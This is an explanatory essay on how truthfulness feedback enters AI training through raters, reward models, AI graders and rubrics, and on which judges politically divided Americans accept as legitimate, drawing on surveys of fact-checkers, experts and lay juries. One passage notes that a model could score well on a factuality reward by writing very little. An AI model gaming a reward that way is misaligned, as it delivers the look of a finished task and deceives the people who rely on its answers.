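# Building truthfulness feedback for AI that politically divided raters accept as legitimate

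## How judgements of truth enter an AI model, and why their source is disputed

Truthfulness feedback is information that a developer gives an AI model, during training or testing, about which statements are true. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. That text contains both true and false statements, and this stage rewards likely wording whether or not it is correct. Developers therefore add another stage, often called post-training, in which they reward some answers and penalise others.

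Truthfulness feedback is made up of truthfulness labels, which are recorded judgements that a statement is true, false, misleading or undecided. Developers use them to train or test a model. Nobody minds who labels most statements, but disputes arise over contested claims, which are factual claims whose truth people dispute along political lines, whatever the state of the evidence. Whoever labels these claims is likely to be accused of partisanship, and so are the model and its maker. In the United States, such accusations have reached government purchasing. Fortune (2025) reported that a presidential order of July 2025 bars federal agencies from buying AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas".

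### Where a developer needs labels

The longest-established way to bring judgements of truth into a model is to use paid raters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired 40 contractors based on a screening test and had them rank alternative answers to the same prompt. The team used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and predicts the raters' approval as a single number. The team then trained the language model to write answers that score highly. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions written to draw out false answers, the resulting model was truthful and informative about twice as often as its predecessor, GPT-3. The rankings do not record judgements of truth separately, because each one combines the raters' views of what is true with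 their views of tone and completeness.

Developers also write rules and have another AI model, the AI grader, apply them. The rules often take the form of a rubric, which *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines as a set of criteria for a given prompt, such as correctness, clarity and safety. In *EvoRubrics* (2026), the grader decides whether an answer meets each criterion. Criteria have positive weights for good features and negative weights for bad ones, and the normalised sum of the weights of the criteria met becomes the reward. Broader documents serve the same purpose, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which states how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* presented it as guidance for the people who rate answers, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as a target for both training and evaluation.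 Anthropic rewards Claude for answers that come closer to written character traits, including a commitment to discuss politics "as objectively and fairly as possible", according to its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025).

A grader can check the answer to a sum against an answer key, but no key exists for a page on tax policy. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) argues that neither fixed rules nor an AI grader alone can reliably assess long factual answers like this. One remedy is to split the answer into single claims and check each against documents from a web search, which can take several minutes per answer. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a reward of this type with added terms for detail and relevance, because a model could otherwise score well by writing very little. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a stricter version that counts an answer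 as correct only if the retrieved evidence supports everything in it.

Finally, labels enter through test sets, which are collections of questions with reference answers or scoring criteria that a developer runs after training. One example is TruthfulQA. Another is the set of about 500 prompts on 100 topics in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), for which the company wrote its own reference answers to guide the AI grader. A test does not alter the model directly, but developers use the scores to choose between versions and decide what to train next.

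Automated grading still depends on human judgements about truth, but people make them earlier in the process. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) had AI models write 7 to 20 criteria per question from existing reference answers, so whoever wrote the reference answer had already decided what was correct. When a grader checks claims against "reliable sources", the choice of sources largely decides the label. The grader has also been post-trained, and *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026) reports that post-training changes which speakers AI fact-checkers treat as credible. Agreement between AI graders doesn't establish that they are correct, because models with similar training could share an error. When Anthropic had different models grade political even-handedness, pairs of graders agreed 92% to 94% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise.

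### One claim, from rating to behaviour

Consider the claim that raising taxes on the wealthy reduces investment. A user asks a model in training whether this is so, and the model produces two answers. Answer A is a plain yes. Answer B states that the effect depends on the tax and that economists disagree about its size. Suppose that 70 of 100 raters prefer B. Reward models commonly turn preferences into scores with this formula, in which $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers:

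$$P(\text{B preferred to A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_B - r_A)}}$$

If 70% of raters prefer B, its score is about 0.85 higher than A's. The developer then adjusts the model to raise its expected score, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If the two answers were equally likely at the start, B is $e^{(r_B - r_A)/\beta}$ times as likely as A at the theoretical optimum, where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. With $\beta$ at 0.2, an illustrative value, this factor is about 69, so a 70–30 split among raters leads the model to choose B over A almost every time.

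If the developer had recruited a different hundred people, 70 of whom preferred A, the same arithmetic would have led the model to give the plain yes almost always. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged this dependence on who is recruited. They wrote that their procedure aligns the model with the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers, and they left it to later work to study how such models perform where people disagree about the right behaviour.

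The influence also extends to claims that nobody rated, since a reward model will score any answer. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models of three sizes on four datasets of ordinary truths and falsehoods, such as school science and facts from Wikipedia. They removed the little political content they found, about 2% of one dataset and under 1% of the others. They then used the models to score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on matched topics. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, although the right-leaning statements scored higher on taxation. Differences in style seemed to explain the result in only one dataset, and the cause is still unexplained.

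The results should be read with caution because an AI model wrote the paired statements and the reward models were small by present standards. A higher score also does not prove error, because on a subject such as climate, one statement may have better evidence behind it. Still, the experiment counts against the idea that a developer can stay out of politics by labelling only unpolitical facts.

### Facts, readings of evidence and values

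Only some statements about taxing the wealthy can be given a truthfulness label. "The top rate of US federal income tax is 37%" is a fact that can be checked against a public record. "A higher rate would reduce investment" is a disputed reading of evidence. Better data might settle it, but competent people weigh the existing studies differently. "The wealthy ought to pay more" is a value judgement. Two people could agree on every figure and still disagree about it because one cares more about equality and the other about growth.

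A truthfulness label records how well the evidence supports a statement, so it suits facts and interpretations of evidence but not values. For a disputed interpretation, the right label may well be "undecided". The developer can also label a more modest statement that can be checked, such as that economists disagree about the size of the effect. Opposing camps share no evidence that would settle a dispute over values, even if moral statements are true or false, as some philosophers hold. A developer that labelled one camp's values "true" would be taking its side. OpenAI's view is that more capable models will not solve this problem, because intelligence alone does not determine how to trade one value against another.

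The European Court of Human Rights also distinguishes facts, which it treats as open to proof, from value judgements, which it does not, but it expects a value judgement to have a "sufficient factual basis". In a case described in Human Rights Law Centre's *Lawyer’s conviction for defaming judges was a violation of freedom of expression*, a lawyer had attacked the conduct of two investigating judges. The court classed the remarks as value judgements and found a basis for them chiefly in the judges' failure to forward a piece of evidence. Labelling can likewise separate the factual part of a claim from the value judgement. For "The wealthy do not pay their fair share", tax records can establish what share the wealthy pay, but not whether it is fair.

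Developers' own rules make coarser distinctions. In the Model Spec of October 2025, OpenAI (2025) told its models to answer factual questions from reliable sources, and generally to give context on moral questions without taking a stance, except on fundamental violations of human rights such as slavery. (OpenAI has since revised the document; its *Model Release Notes* list an August 2026 update that clarifies how to handle false or unsupported premises.) The Spec's model answer on whether to tax the wealthy more attributes the investment claim to opponents of the tax without assessing it, which is a reasonable way to treat a value but leaves an empirical question unexamined. Anthropic asks for several perspectives wherever "empirical or moral consensus" is lacking, which puts disputed evidence and disputed values under one rule. Someone still has to decide whether an empirical consensus exists,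 and on contested claims that decision can itself be called partisan.

An answer can still be unfair when the labels are correct. OpenAI counts one-sided selection and framing as political bias even when each fact is right.

### Accuracy, coverage and legitimacy

Accuracy is the share of issued labels that are correct. Coverage is the share of claims needing a label that receive one. If a developer needs labels for 100 claims and a panel issues 40, of which 36 are correct, accuracy is 90% and coverage is 40%. Coverage includes claims labelled "undecided", because somebody has examined them and recorded the result, but not claims that nobody has judged. To measure accuracy, a developer needs a standard outside the panel, such as later official data or a specialist review. On contested claims, people may dispute that standard too.

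Legitimacy is a property of the judge and the procedure, and the word has two senses that are easy to confuse. One is perceived legitimacy, which is people's acceptance that a body has the right to decide, even when they disagree with its decision. Surveys can measure it. It differs from a reputation for fairness. Stanford HAI's *Algorithms and the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation* (2022) summarises a survey about decisions to remove posts, in which US Facebook users rated algorithms the most impartial decision-makers but less legitimate than panels of experts.

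A judge has normative legitimacy if it deserves acceptance. There is no agreed test of this for truthfulness labels. The closest thing in a developer's own rules is a set of questions in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Claude should act and why. The questions are whether people widely recognise the process as fair, whether meaningful checks apply, and whether the action takes place in the open. Anthropic wrote them about political and economic power, but they apply fairly easily to truthfulness labels too. One can ask who picked the judges, who can overturn their decisions, and whether outsiders can see their reasons.

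A label can have perceived legitimacy without normative legitimacy, or the reverse. Suppose a company advertises a panel with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and voters of both parties trust it, but staff secretly discard the votes they dislike. The panel's label for a claim about taxes and investment has perceived but not normative legitimacy. Now suppose another panel publishes its evidence and votes and hears appeals from anyone, but a popular broadcaster has persuaded half the country that it is a front for one party. Its label has normative legitimacy, but half the country rejects it. Either panel could be right or wrong about the claim.

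A developer who uses labels from a distrusted source may see them rejected even when they are correct. This is a real risk in the US, where surveys have found Republicans much more doubtful of fact-checkers than Democrats are. A label that everyone accepts may still be wrong, because both sides can share a mistake, and some claims may never get such a label. For example, Community Notes, a system on the social network X, publishes a correction only when raters who usually disagree find it helpful, and many proposed corrections go unpublished.

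If no note wins agreement, the platform leaves the post without one and asserts nothing. A model asked about taxes and investment has to produce some text, and where no label exists, its answer will depend on the original training text and the labels on other claims. OpenAI's rules call refusing to discuss a polarizing topic "itself a form of agenda", and the company's bias test penalises refusals that lack a valid justification. Anthropic's constitution treats deliberately non-committal answers, given to avoid controversy, as a breach of honesty. It also warns that a model talking with so many people at once can affect society far more than one person who nudges others towards the same views. Readers can compare a note with the post beside it, but the labels used in training are not visible in a model's answer, so someone who reads its sentence about investment cannot see which raters preferred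 it, or how many did not.

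## Choosing who judges: fact-checkers, subject experts, lay juries or algorithms

A developer can get truthfulness labels from roughly four kinds of judge. Professional fact-checkers compare public statements with evidence and publish verdicts. Subject experts, such as doctors or economists, know the field a claim belongs to. A lay jury is a group of ordinary people. The organiser may pick them at random or recruit a balanced panel, in which the political sides have equal weight. An algorithm, today usually an AI model, can label far more claims than any group of people. Fact-checkers already do this work for a living, but in the United States many Republicans suspect them of taking sides.

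### How much distrust there is

In a Pew Research Center survey of early 2019, 70% of Republicans said fact-checkers tend to favour one side, compared with 29% of Democrats and 47% of independents, as Walker and Gottfried (2019) reported in *Republicans far more likely than Democrats to say fact-checkers tend to favor*. Even more people in both parties, 89% of Republicans and 57% of Democrats, said that news organisations favour one side. Some of the suspicion of fact-checkers may therefore be suspicion of journalism in general.

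Later polls asked different questions, so they cannot show whether the gap has grown. Several date from January 2025, when Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, ended its partnership with US fact-checkers and announced that users would write and rate corrections instead. In YouGov's *Social Media and Free Speech* (2025), 62% of respondents called political bias among fact-checkers a very or somewhat serious problem on social media. But when asked to choose the best response to false posts, a third of respondents preferred deleting them, 28% picked context from fact-checking organisations and 8% picked context from users. Boston University's *Across parties, Americans accept removal of false health info by social media* (2025) describes a poll about unverified health posts in which 63% of adults, including 55% of Republicans, found it acceptable for platforms to rely on independent fact-checkers,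 and 48% of adults said the same of user-written notes.

The misinformation researchers David Rand and Cameron Martel ran a poll on who should judge posts and reported it in *We need content moderation*, an article in The Hill. Of the respondents, 39% wanted fact-checkers alone, 8% wanted users alone and 40% wanted both together. Support for users alone was only slightly higher among Republicans, at 11%.

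Polls that worded the question differently gave results more favorable to Meta. When a poll for Issues & Insights (2025), a conservative outlet, asked whether the change was a victory for free speech, a plurality said yes. CivicScience's *Meta's content policy changes draw mixed reaction* put support at 36% and opposition at 32%, but its question also covered looser moderation of political content. Both questions measure general feeling about moderation. The polls that offered fact-checkers and users as alternatives are more relevant to a developer choosing who should judge, and fact-checkers came out ahead in them.

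Trust in journalists and government agencies also differs by party. Pew Research Center (2026) found in September 2026 that 50% of Republicans and 73% of Democrats had at least some trust in national news organisations. Gallup used a stricter measure the year before and found that only 8% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats had a "great" or "fair" amount of trust in the media, according to Fox News' *American trust in media reaches record low in new Gallup poll*. Trust in government agencies depends on who is in power. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), the share of Democrats with at least moderate trust in what federal agencies say about the government fell from 72% in 2024 to 41% in 2026, while the Republican share rose from 26% to 49%. A developer that used an agency's labels could therefore lose much of its audience after an election.

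In the same survey, 49% of respondents said verification by scientists would make them very likely to consider information factual, and 39% said the same of a non-partisan source. Fewer said so of verification by the media (17%), most people thinking the information is true (11%), or verification by an AI bot (9%).

### The critics' case

Some critics complain about fact-checkers' verdicts. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that fact-checkers had been "too politically biased and have destroyed more trust than they have created", according to PolitiFact, a fact-checking outlet that had worked with Meta. Issues & Insights argued that Facebook's rules used progressive politics as a template for stifling speech. In Kornick's report, Tim Graham, executive editor of NewsBusters, which looks for liberal bias in the media, told Fox News that fact-checkers let comparisons of Donald Trump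 to Hitler pass but "pounce" when someone calls a Democrat a socialist.

A separate complaint is about which politicians get checked, and it would stand even if every verdict were right. NewsBusters' *'Nonpartisan'??* (2025) counted PolitiFact's rulings on named politicians and officials from January to May 2025. PolitiFact rated Republicans "Mostly False" or worse in 58 of 68 checks, and Democrats in 9 of 23. NewsBusters said it was not disputing the individual verdicts, but alleged "aggressive partisan targeting" because Republicans faced about three times as many checks. The counts can't prove this, because they would look the same if Republicans had made more false statements worth checking. But selection matters for AI too, because whoever picks the claims influences the model, as does whoever labels them.

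*Declining support for policing online falsities buttresses an executive order*, from the conservative think tank AEI, calls it "highly problematic" that most Americans trust others, especially government officials, to decide what is false. Someone who holds this view would object to any choice of judge.

Fact-checkers reject the charge of bias. One of them, Angie Drobnic Holan, said in a story carried by MarketBeat that the charge comes from people who want to "exaggerate and lie without rebuttal or contradiction". Sanders (2025), PolitiFact's editor, wrote in *Meta breaks up with fact-checkers. Here's how it affects PolitiFact* that the censorious programme Meta described was not the one she knew. Meta set the rules and the penalties, and the fact-checkers' programme did not remove posts.

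In *Meta Dropped Fact-Checking Because of Politics*, Stray and Sneider (2025) say they think the fact-checkers were mostly accurate. One reason they give is that politically balanced groups of lay people tend to reach the same verdicts. They also think conservative distrust was rational, since journalists at the big outlets lean left and people have good reason to distrust a censor who doesn't share their politics. They argue that, in hindsight, fact-checking organisations should have visibly hired conservatives.

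MIT Sloan's *Warning labels from fact checkers work* (2024) describes a survey in which Republican-leaning participants trusted fact-checkers less, regardless of whether the organisation leaned left or right. Republicans who knew more about how journalists produce news, or who did better on a reasoning test, were even more distrustful. Teaching people how fact-checking works may therefore do little to increase their trust.

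### Nine judges compared

Trust in fact-checkers needs to be compared with trust in the alternatives, which might be lower. *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* (Martel, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) compared nine possible judges in a survey of 3,000 Americans, conducted in July and August 2023 with quotas to match the national population. Each respondent rated 20 imaginary juries that would decide whether to label online content "harmfully misleading" on a platform such as Facebook. Jurors would receive background information and could search for more.

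Three of the juries were made up of experts: one of subject specialists (domain experts), one of professional fact-checkers and one of professional journalists. Three were made up of lay people: one drawn at random from a nationally representative pool, one drawn at random from the platform's users and one "politically balanced jury". For comparison, the researchers added an algorithm, the head of the company and a coin flip.

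Respondents had to imagine that the jury had made a decision they disagreed with, because perceived legitimacy matters most in that case. They then rated their agreement with five statements, for example that the jury can be trusted and that it should be the authority making such decisions. The legitimacy score is the average of the five answers, on a scale from 1 to 7 with 4 as neutral.

The table gives scores for the simplest version of each judge. Jurors don't discuss the content with each other, and lay juries have three members who haven't taken a test.

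| Who decides | Legitimacy score |
|---|---|
| Domain experts | 4.17 |
| Professional fact-checkers | 4.14 |
| Professional journalists | 3.72 |
| Politically balanced lay jury | 3.61 |
| Nationally representative lay jury | 3.45 |
| Jury of the platform's users | 3.15 |
| Computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| Head of the company | 2.79 |
| Coin flip | 2.78 |

Fact-checkers scored almost as high as domain experts, and the gap may be due to chance. Both scored well above every lay jury. The algorithm scored only about 0.2 points higher than the coin flip.

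Lay juries scored a good deal higher with better design. All three kinds did better with 30 members than with three, but expanding from 30 to 3,000 brought no further gain. They also scored higher when jurors had passed a test of news knowledge and reasoning. Discussion among members raised the scores of most panels, including a gain of 0.16 points for domain experts, but the estimated gain was about zero for a balanced jury of three without a test.

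With 30 members, a test and discussion, the representative jury scored 4.21 and the balanced jury 4.15, about the same as domain experts who work separately. Domain experts who confer scored higher, at about 4.33. That lead disappeared when respondents had to choose between two juries, where the best lay juries and the conferring experts each won about two-thirds of the time. The comparison somewhat favors lay people, because these lay juries had 30 members and every expert panel had only three.

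A feature can make verdicts more acceptable to the public without making them more accurate. Martel and colleagues note mixed evidence on whether discussion makes groups more accurate, since less competent members can sway the rest. A developer that adds discussion because the public likes it could end up with worse labels.

### Where the parties differ

Democrats and Republicans rated lay juries similarly, but Republicans rated domain experts and fact-checkers lower than Democrats did, and the gap was larger for fact-checkers. Even so, Republicans, like Democrats, rated these two groups highest, as long as the lay juries had no special features.

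Well-designed juries changed the order among Republicans, who rated a 30-member lay jury that took a test and discussed its cases above expert panels that also discussed theirs. Democrats still preferred the experts, and independents saw no real difference (4.01 for the lay jury, 3.98 for the experts). The expert scores average three groups, however, and journalists lower the average. When the groups are separated, Republicans rated both domain experts who conferred and the best lay juries close to neutral. These results don't show that Republicans would rather have 30 members of the public than doctors judge a medical claim.

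Martel and colleagues infer that Republicans rate experts lower because of who the experts are, not what they know. Republicans rated lay juries higher when the jurors had passed a knowledge test, which suggests that they value competence. The inference fits less well with another result: the test made no detectable difference to Republicans' ratings of politically balanced juries, the kind that a developer worried about partisanship would probably choose. Some Republicans may have wondered who would write the test, but the researchers did not ask about this.

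### Agreement with the decision counts for more

An earlier experiment also favoured experts, and it tested something that the larger survey had held fixed. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) analysed responses from 93 US Facebook users in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, the study behind the Stanford summary mentioned in the previous section. The researchers collected real Facebook posts that might count as incitement, hate speech or misinformation, and kept nine on which opinion was sharply divided. Each participant saw four posts, each with a decision to remove it or leave it up. The researchers picked each decision at random and attributed it to a paid contractor, an algorithm, an expert panel or a jury of users.

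On a legitimacy scale with a 20-point range, the expert panel scored 1.8 points above the algorithm and 1.7 above the jury. The other differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Whether participants agreed with the decision mattered much more, with a gap of about 7.4 points between full disagreement and full agreement. The researchers also found no sign that people more readily accepted a decision they disagreed with from one judge than from another, although a study of this size could easily miss a modest effect.

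When participants explained their doubts about juries in their own words, about 30% feared that jurors would impose their own views, and 26% thought the vetting would be too loose. One objected that jurors "could be just about anybody". They were thinking of juries of random Facebook users, the weakest type of lay jury in the later survey. An organiser can address some of these doubts through recruitment and testing, but a panel that labels contested claims will still regularly disappoint one side. On this evidence, no choice of panel prevents that disappointment from affecting how people see the panel.

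### Do people heed a judge they distrust?

Fact-checkers' warnings reduce belief in false news to some extent, even among people who distrust fact-checkers. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. Some saw news posts with fact-checkers' warnings on most of the false ones, and others saw the posts without warnings. The warnings reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% on average, and by 12.9% among the people who distrusted fact-checkers most. They reduced willingness to share those headlines by 24.7% on average, and by 16.7% among the most distrustful.

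MIT Sloan reports that the warnings did not backfire in any group. The researchers suggest that a warning may prompt people to look at a headline more critically or to worry about their reputation. They also suggest that some Republicans may express distrust because political leaders have cued them to, without holding the view very deeply. But Stray and Sneider cite a 2023 study in which fact-checks were 52% more likely to backfire when they came from someone on the other political side.

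People can be influenced by a judge they don't consider legitimate. Someone may believe a headline less after seeing a warning and still deny that Facebook's partners had any right to issue it. In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, Horne (2024) showed 2,049 Facebook and Twitter users a set of posts, half of them false. Depending on the group, the false posts carried a warning from the platform, other users, fact-checkers or an AI tool, or no warning at all. Warnings from all four sources lowered trust in the false posts by similar amounts. But among people with little trust in news organisations, the AI tool's warnings had more than twice the effect of the fact-checkers' (0.47 against 0.21 standard deviations). In the nine-judge survey, respondents had rated an algorithm barely above a coin flip as a decision-maker. The two studies asked different people different questions, but together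 they suggest that an AI grader's labels could change people's minds even if the public objects to the grader.

### The source or the explanation?

Supporters of user-written corrections often cite *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* (Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs, 2024). In its experiment, 1,810 Americans saw 36 real posts from X, half of them misleading. For one group, the misleading posts carried only a flag saying that expert fact-checkers had judged them misleading. A second group saw the same flag attributed to community fact-checkers. A third saw a community note, a short text explaining what was wrong with the post. A control group saw no corrections. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.59 for the expert flag, 0.57 for the community flag and 0.63 for the note.

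The gain in trust seems to come from the explanation rather than from people trusting their peers more than experts, because the bare community flag did slightly worse than the bare expert flag. In a follow-up with 675 people, some saw the community flag and the note together. Adding the explanation raised trust by 5.4 percentage points compared with the bare community flag in the first experiment. The increase was 6.7 points among Trump supporters, who had less trust to begin with, and 3.5 points among Biden supporters.

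No group saw an expert verdict with an equally full explanation, so the experiment can't show whether well-explained checks by professionals would match or beat the notes. The sample also favoured the notes, because raters with different views had already approved all of them and every post they corrected was misleading. Participants who said they rely little on fact-checks, the people a developer would most like to persuade, trusted the notes no more than the expert flags. The notes also weren't clearly better than the expert flags at helping people tell misleading posts from sound ones.

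Still, the finding is useful because a developer can explain its labels whoever the judges are. It could publish the evidence and reasoning behind each label and train the model to give the main reasons in its answers. In an AP-NORC poll, 71% of adults said an account of how information was gathered was very or extremely important in deciding whether it was factual, while 21% said the same about agreeing with it. People may not describe their own standards accurately to pollsters, but these answers are consistent with the experiment.

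### From imaginary juries to a training set

People who distrust fact-checkers don't necessarily see lay judges as more legitimate. If a developer replaced its fact-checkers with three randomly chosen users, both Republicans and Democrats would probably see its process as less legitimate. A balanced or representative panel of about 30 people who have passed a test is a serious alternative, especially where acceptance by Republicans matters most. A much larger panel might be worth paying for for other reasons, but the survey gives no reason to expect that people would accept it more readily.

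Another reason to look beyond professionals is that they can check relatively few claims. Stray and Sneider cite a count of 302 fact-checks of US Facebook content in January 2020, or about ten a day across all of Meta's partners. Training labels are less urgent than checks on social media, where a false post can spread within hours, but a developer may need labels for many thousands of claims. Lay people can label more claims than professionals can, and studies have found that groups of them often agree with professionals.

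The two can also work together, as 40% of respondents wanted in the poll by Rand and Martel. Pan and colleagues recommend that an independent expert panel draft a platform's guidelines and hear appeals in the most controversial cases. For truthfulness labels, experts could write the instructions and review disputed claims while a balanced panel rates the rest. None of these studies measured whether people would find this combination more legitimate than either group alone.

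None of the imaginary juries dealt with training an AI model. Each judged a piece of content, and its decision would appear as a visible label on that content. In training, the panel's ratings may go into a reward model, which then scores answers about claims no juror has seen. A user who dislikes the chatbot's answer may well regard the algorithm as the real judge, and algorithms scored badly. Martel and colleagues suggest that juries could set the standards for training an algorithm and so pass on some of their legitimacy. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

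Respondents also only imagined disagreeing with the juries. They never saw a ruling on vaccines or election fraud, let alone a series of rulings that went against their own party. Real disagreement strongly affected ratings in the smaller experiment, so a panel could start with the public's goodwill and lose it within months. A survey about a single imagined decision would not detect this. The surveys were American, too, and the larger one is more than three years old.

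Finally, respondents knew only that the jury was "politically balanced", and could imagine the rest as they liked. A developer has to decide who counts as a conservative, where to find jurors, what to pay them and which claims to show them. Critics can attack each of those decisions, as NewsBusters did with PolitiFact's choice of whom to check.

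## Choosing the claims and collecting ratings from a balanced panel

The organiser of a balanced panel has to decide which claims the panel will rate, how to word them, whom to recruit and what evidence to show. A poor decision on any of these can bias the labels even if every rater is honest. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), the best-known test of such a panel, compared 1,128 lay raters with three professional fact-checkers on 207 news articles. Its design is a useful guide to most of the steps, but a developer would need to change the parts that are weak.

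### Sampling claims by a fixed rule

If the organiser picks claims by hand, one side can complain that its claims are singled out for checking, as NewsBusters did about PolitiFact. If raters pick the claims, they may choose mostly those from the other side. Martel (2024) cites evidence that people in community fact-checking systems are more likely to flag posts from the other political side, and warns that partisans may report accurate content because they oppose it. The organiser can reduce both problems by publishing a sampling rule before seeing any claims, then assigning claims to raters at random.

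Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021), in *Moderating with the Mob*, chose articles by a rule that outsiders could repeat. They made three lists of low-quality news sources, one left-leaning, one right-leaning and one without a clear slant. Each day they took the most popular article of the previous 24 hours from each list.

Allen and colleagues had less control over which articles they used. Facebook's software picked 796 links for them, favoring articles that were widely shared, dealt with civic or health topics, or looked likely to be false. The researchers dropped 34 dead links and 299 articles with no factual claim in the headline or opening sentence, then drew 207 of the rest at random. They could not audit Facebook's software, and they acknowledged that the company might have supplied easy articles to make crowd ratings look good. However, lay raters did better on headlines that researchers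 had picked for an earlier study, so Facebook's articles were at least harder than those.

A chatbot developer could take a random sample of the factual political questions people ask its model, sort them by which side usually makes the claim being asked about, and keep the same number from each side. It should not also require the same number of "false" verdicts for each side. If one side's claims are false more often, that quota would make some labels wrong. The experiment in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) did balance its news headlines by truth as well as political leaning, but its researchers already had a verdict on each headline, which a labelling panel does not have when it starts.

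It also matters which side a claim's wording favours. Draws and colleagues (2022) found that crowd raters generally overestimate how true statements are. If every claim about a tax in the sample uses its opponents' wording, this tendency will favour their side. The organiser can show half the raters "raising taxes on the wealthy reduces investment" and the other half "raising taxes on the wealthy does not reduce investment", then check whether the two sets of ratings are consistent.

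### Splitting compound claims

Suppose the sampling rule selects this sentence: "The 2017 tax cut went mostly to the wealthy and wrecked the budget without raising anyone's wages." It contains several factual claims and a value judgement, which the organiser could separate as follows.

| Part | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| The top fifth of US households by income received more than half of the total tax reduction in 2018. | Estimates based on tax records |
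| The federal deficit was larger in 2018 than in 2017. | Government accounts |
| The 2018 deficit was larger than it would have been without the tax cut. | Budget models, which rely on assumptions about growth |
| Average wages, after inflation, did not rise in the two years after the cut. | Official wage statistics |
| The tax cut did not cause wages to rise. | Economic studies, which may disagree |
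| The effect on the budget was bad enough to call it "wrecked". | Nothing that both sides would accept, so the panel does not rate it |

Without the split, two raters who both accept the first three factual parts and reject the other two could still rate the whole sentence differently, because true, misleading and false would all be reasonable ratings. News articles pose the same difficulty because they contain several claims, as Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) note in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*. Allen and colleagues asked people to assess each article's central claim, so the raters had to decide which claim was central.

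The case for splitting rests more on this reasoning than on experiments, but related evidence suggests that precise wording reduces the influence of people's politics on how they interpret a sentence. *Whose truth is it anyway?* (van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,000 people in the Netherlands and 2,000 in the United States. Participants read a sentence about a party and said what position the party was taking. Some sentences were explicit, such as "Republicans say immigration should be made more difficult." Others were vague, such as "Republicans say many immigrants are crossing our borders."

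Almost everyone gave the expected answer on the explicit sentences, however far they stood from the party. On the vague sentences, most people inferred a position that the words did not state, and their own politics made a difference of roughly 5 to 10 percentage points, in opposite directions in the two countries. The task was to identify a position rather than judge truth, so the result applies to truthfulness ratings only by analogy.

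Splitting a claim also requires judgement. The table defines the wealthy as the top fifth of households, and a claim about the top 1% could get a different answer. It also replaces "anyone's wages" with average wages, because one person with a pay rise would refute the literal wording. The organiser could ask people from both sides to agree on the parts before anyone looks at the evidence. Where they can't agree, the organiser could include two versions. The parts should cover what the sentence implies as well as what it states, which is why the table has a separate row on whether the cut affected wages.

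### Wording the question

Allen and colleagues first asked raters to label each article "true", "misleading", "false" or "not sure". Raters then used seven-point scales to rate whether the article described an event that actually happened, and whether it was true, accurate, reliable, trustworthy, objective and written in an unbiased way. These seven ratings were so strongly correlated that the researchers averaged them into one score.

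That works for ranking news articles but is less suitable for truthfulness labels. An accurate article in an angry tone would lose points for objectivity, but a developer only wants to know how accurate it is. A better question for each part of a claim might be "How well does the evidence support this statement?"

"Not sure" is a problem too, because it can mean either that the rater doesn't know or that the evidence doesn't settle the matter. When the fact-checkers' most common verdict was that they could not determine the answer, the main analysis grouped the article with false and misleading ones. A developer that wants to use the label "undecided" should offer raters two answers, such as "the evidence does not settle this" and "I am unable to judge".

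Resnick and colleagues used the term "misleading", which covers more deception than "false" because it includes true statements that leave a false impression. But it requires raters to guess what other readers will conclude, and partisans may well guess differently. Asking separately about accuracy and the likely impression would at least show which question raters disagree on.

Long questionnaires seem to lower the quality of ratings. In *Crowdsourced Fact-checking*, La Barbera, Maddalena and colleagues (2024) tried to explain why crowds were about 83% accurate at separating true claims from false ones in some studies but only 57% to 63% accurate in others. In two of the studies with lower accuracy, each rater had to give 99 judgements, and some raters found the terms confusing. La Barbera and colleagues shortened the task, renamed the confusing terms, showed one step at a time, picked newer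 claims and recruited from Prolific, a survey platform with a better reputation for data quality than Amazon Mechanical Turk. Agreement with expert verdicts rose substantially, but they made all the changes together, so it is unclear which ones helped.

### Recruiting equal numbers from each side

"Balanced" can refer to party, ideology or share of the population, and these produce different panels. Allen and colleagues balanced by party. They asked every rater to place themselves on a six-point scale from "Strong Democrat" to "Strong Republican" with no midpoint, then drew equal numbers from each half. This keeps independents on the panel, but it assigns people with no real preference to a side. It also treats weak and strong supporters alike, so a panel of 13 committed Democrats and 13 people who barely prefer the Republicans would count as balanced.

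Resnick and colleagues took account of both party and ideology. This gives a clearer contrast between the sides, but the organiser must then decide what to do with moderate Republicans and conservative Democrats. Another option is to make independents a third group of equal size, as *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* describes for one of its samples. Independents would then often decide the result when the two parties disagree, and critics could reasonably ask which way the independents lean.

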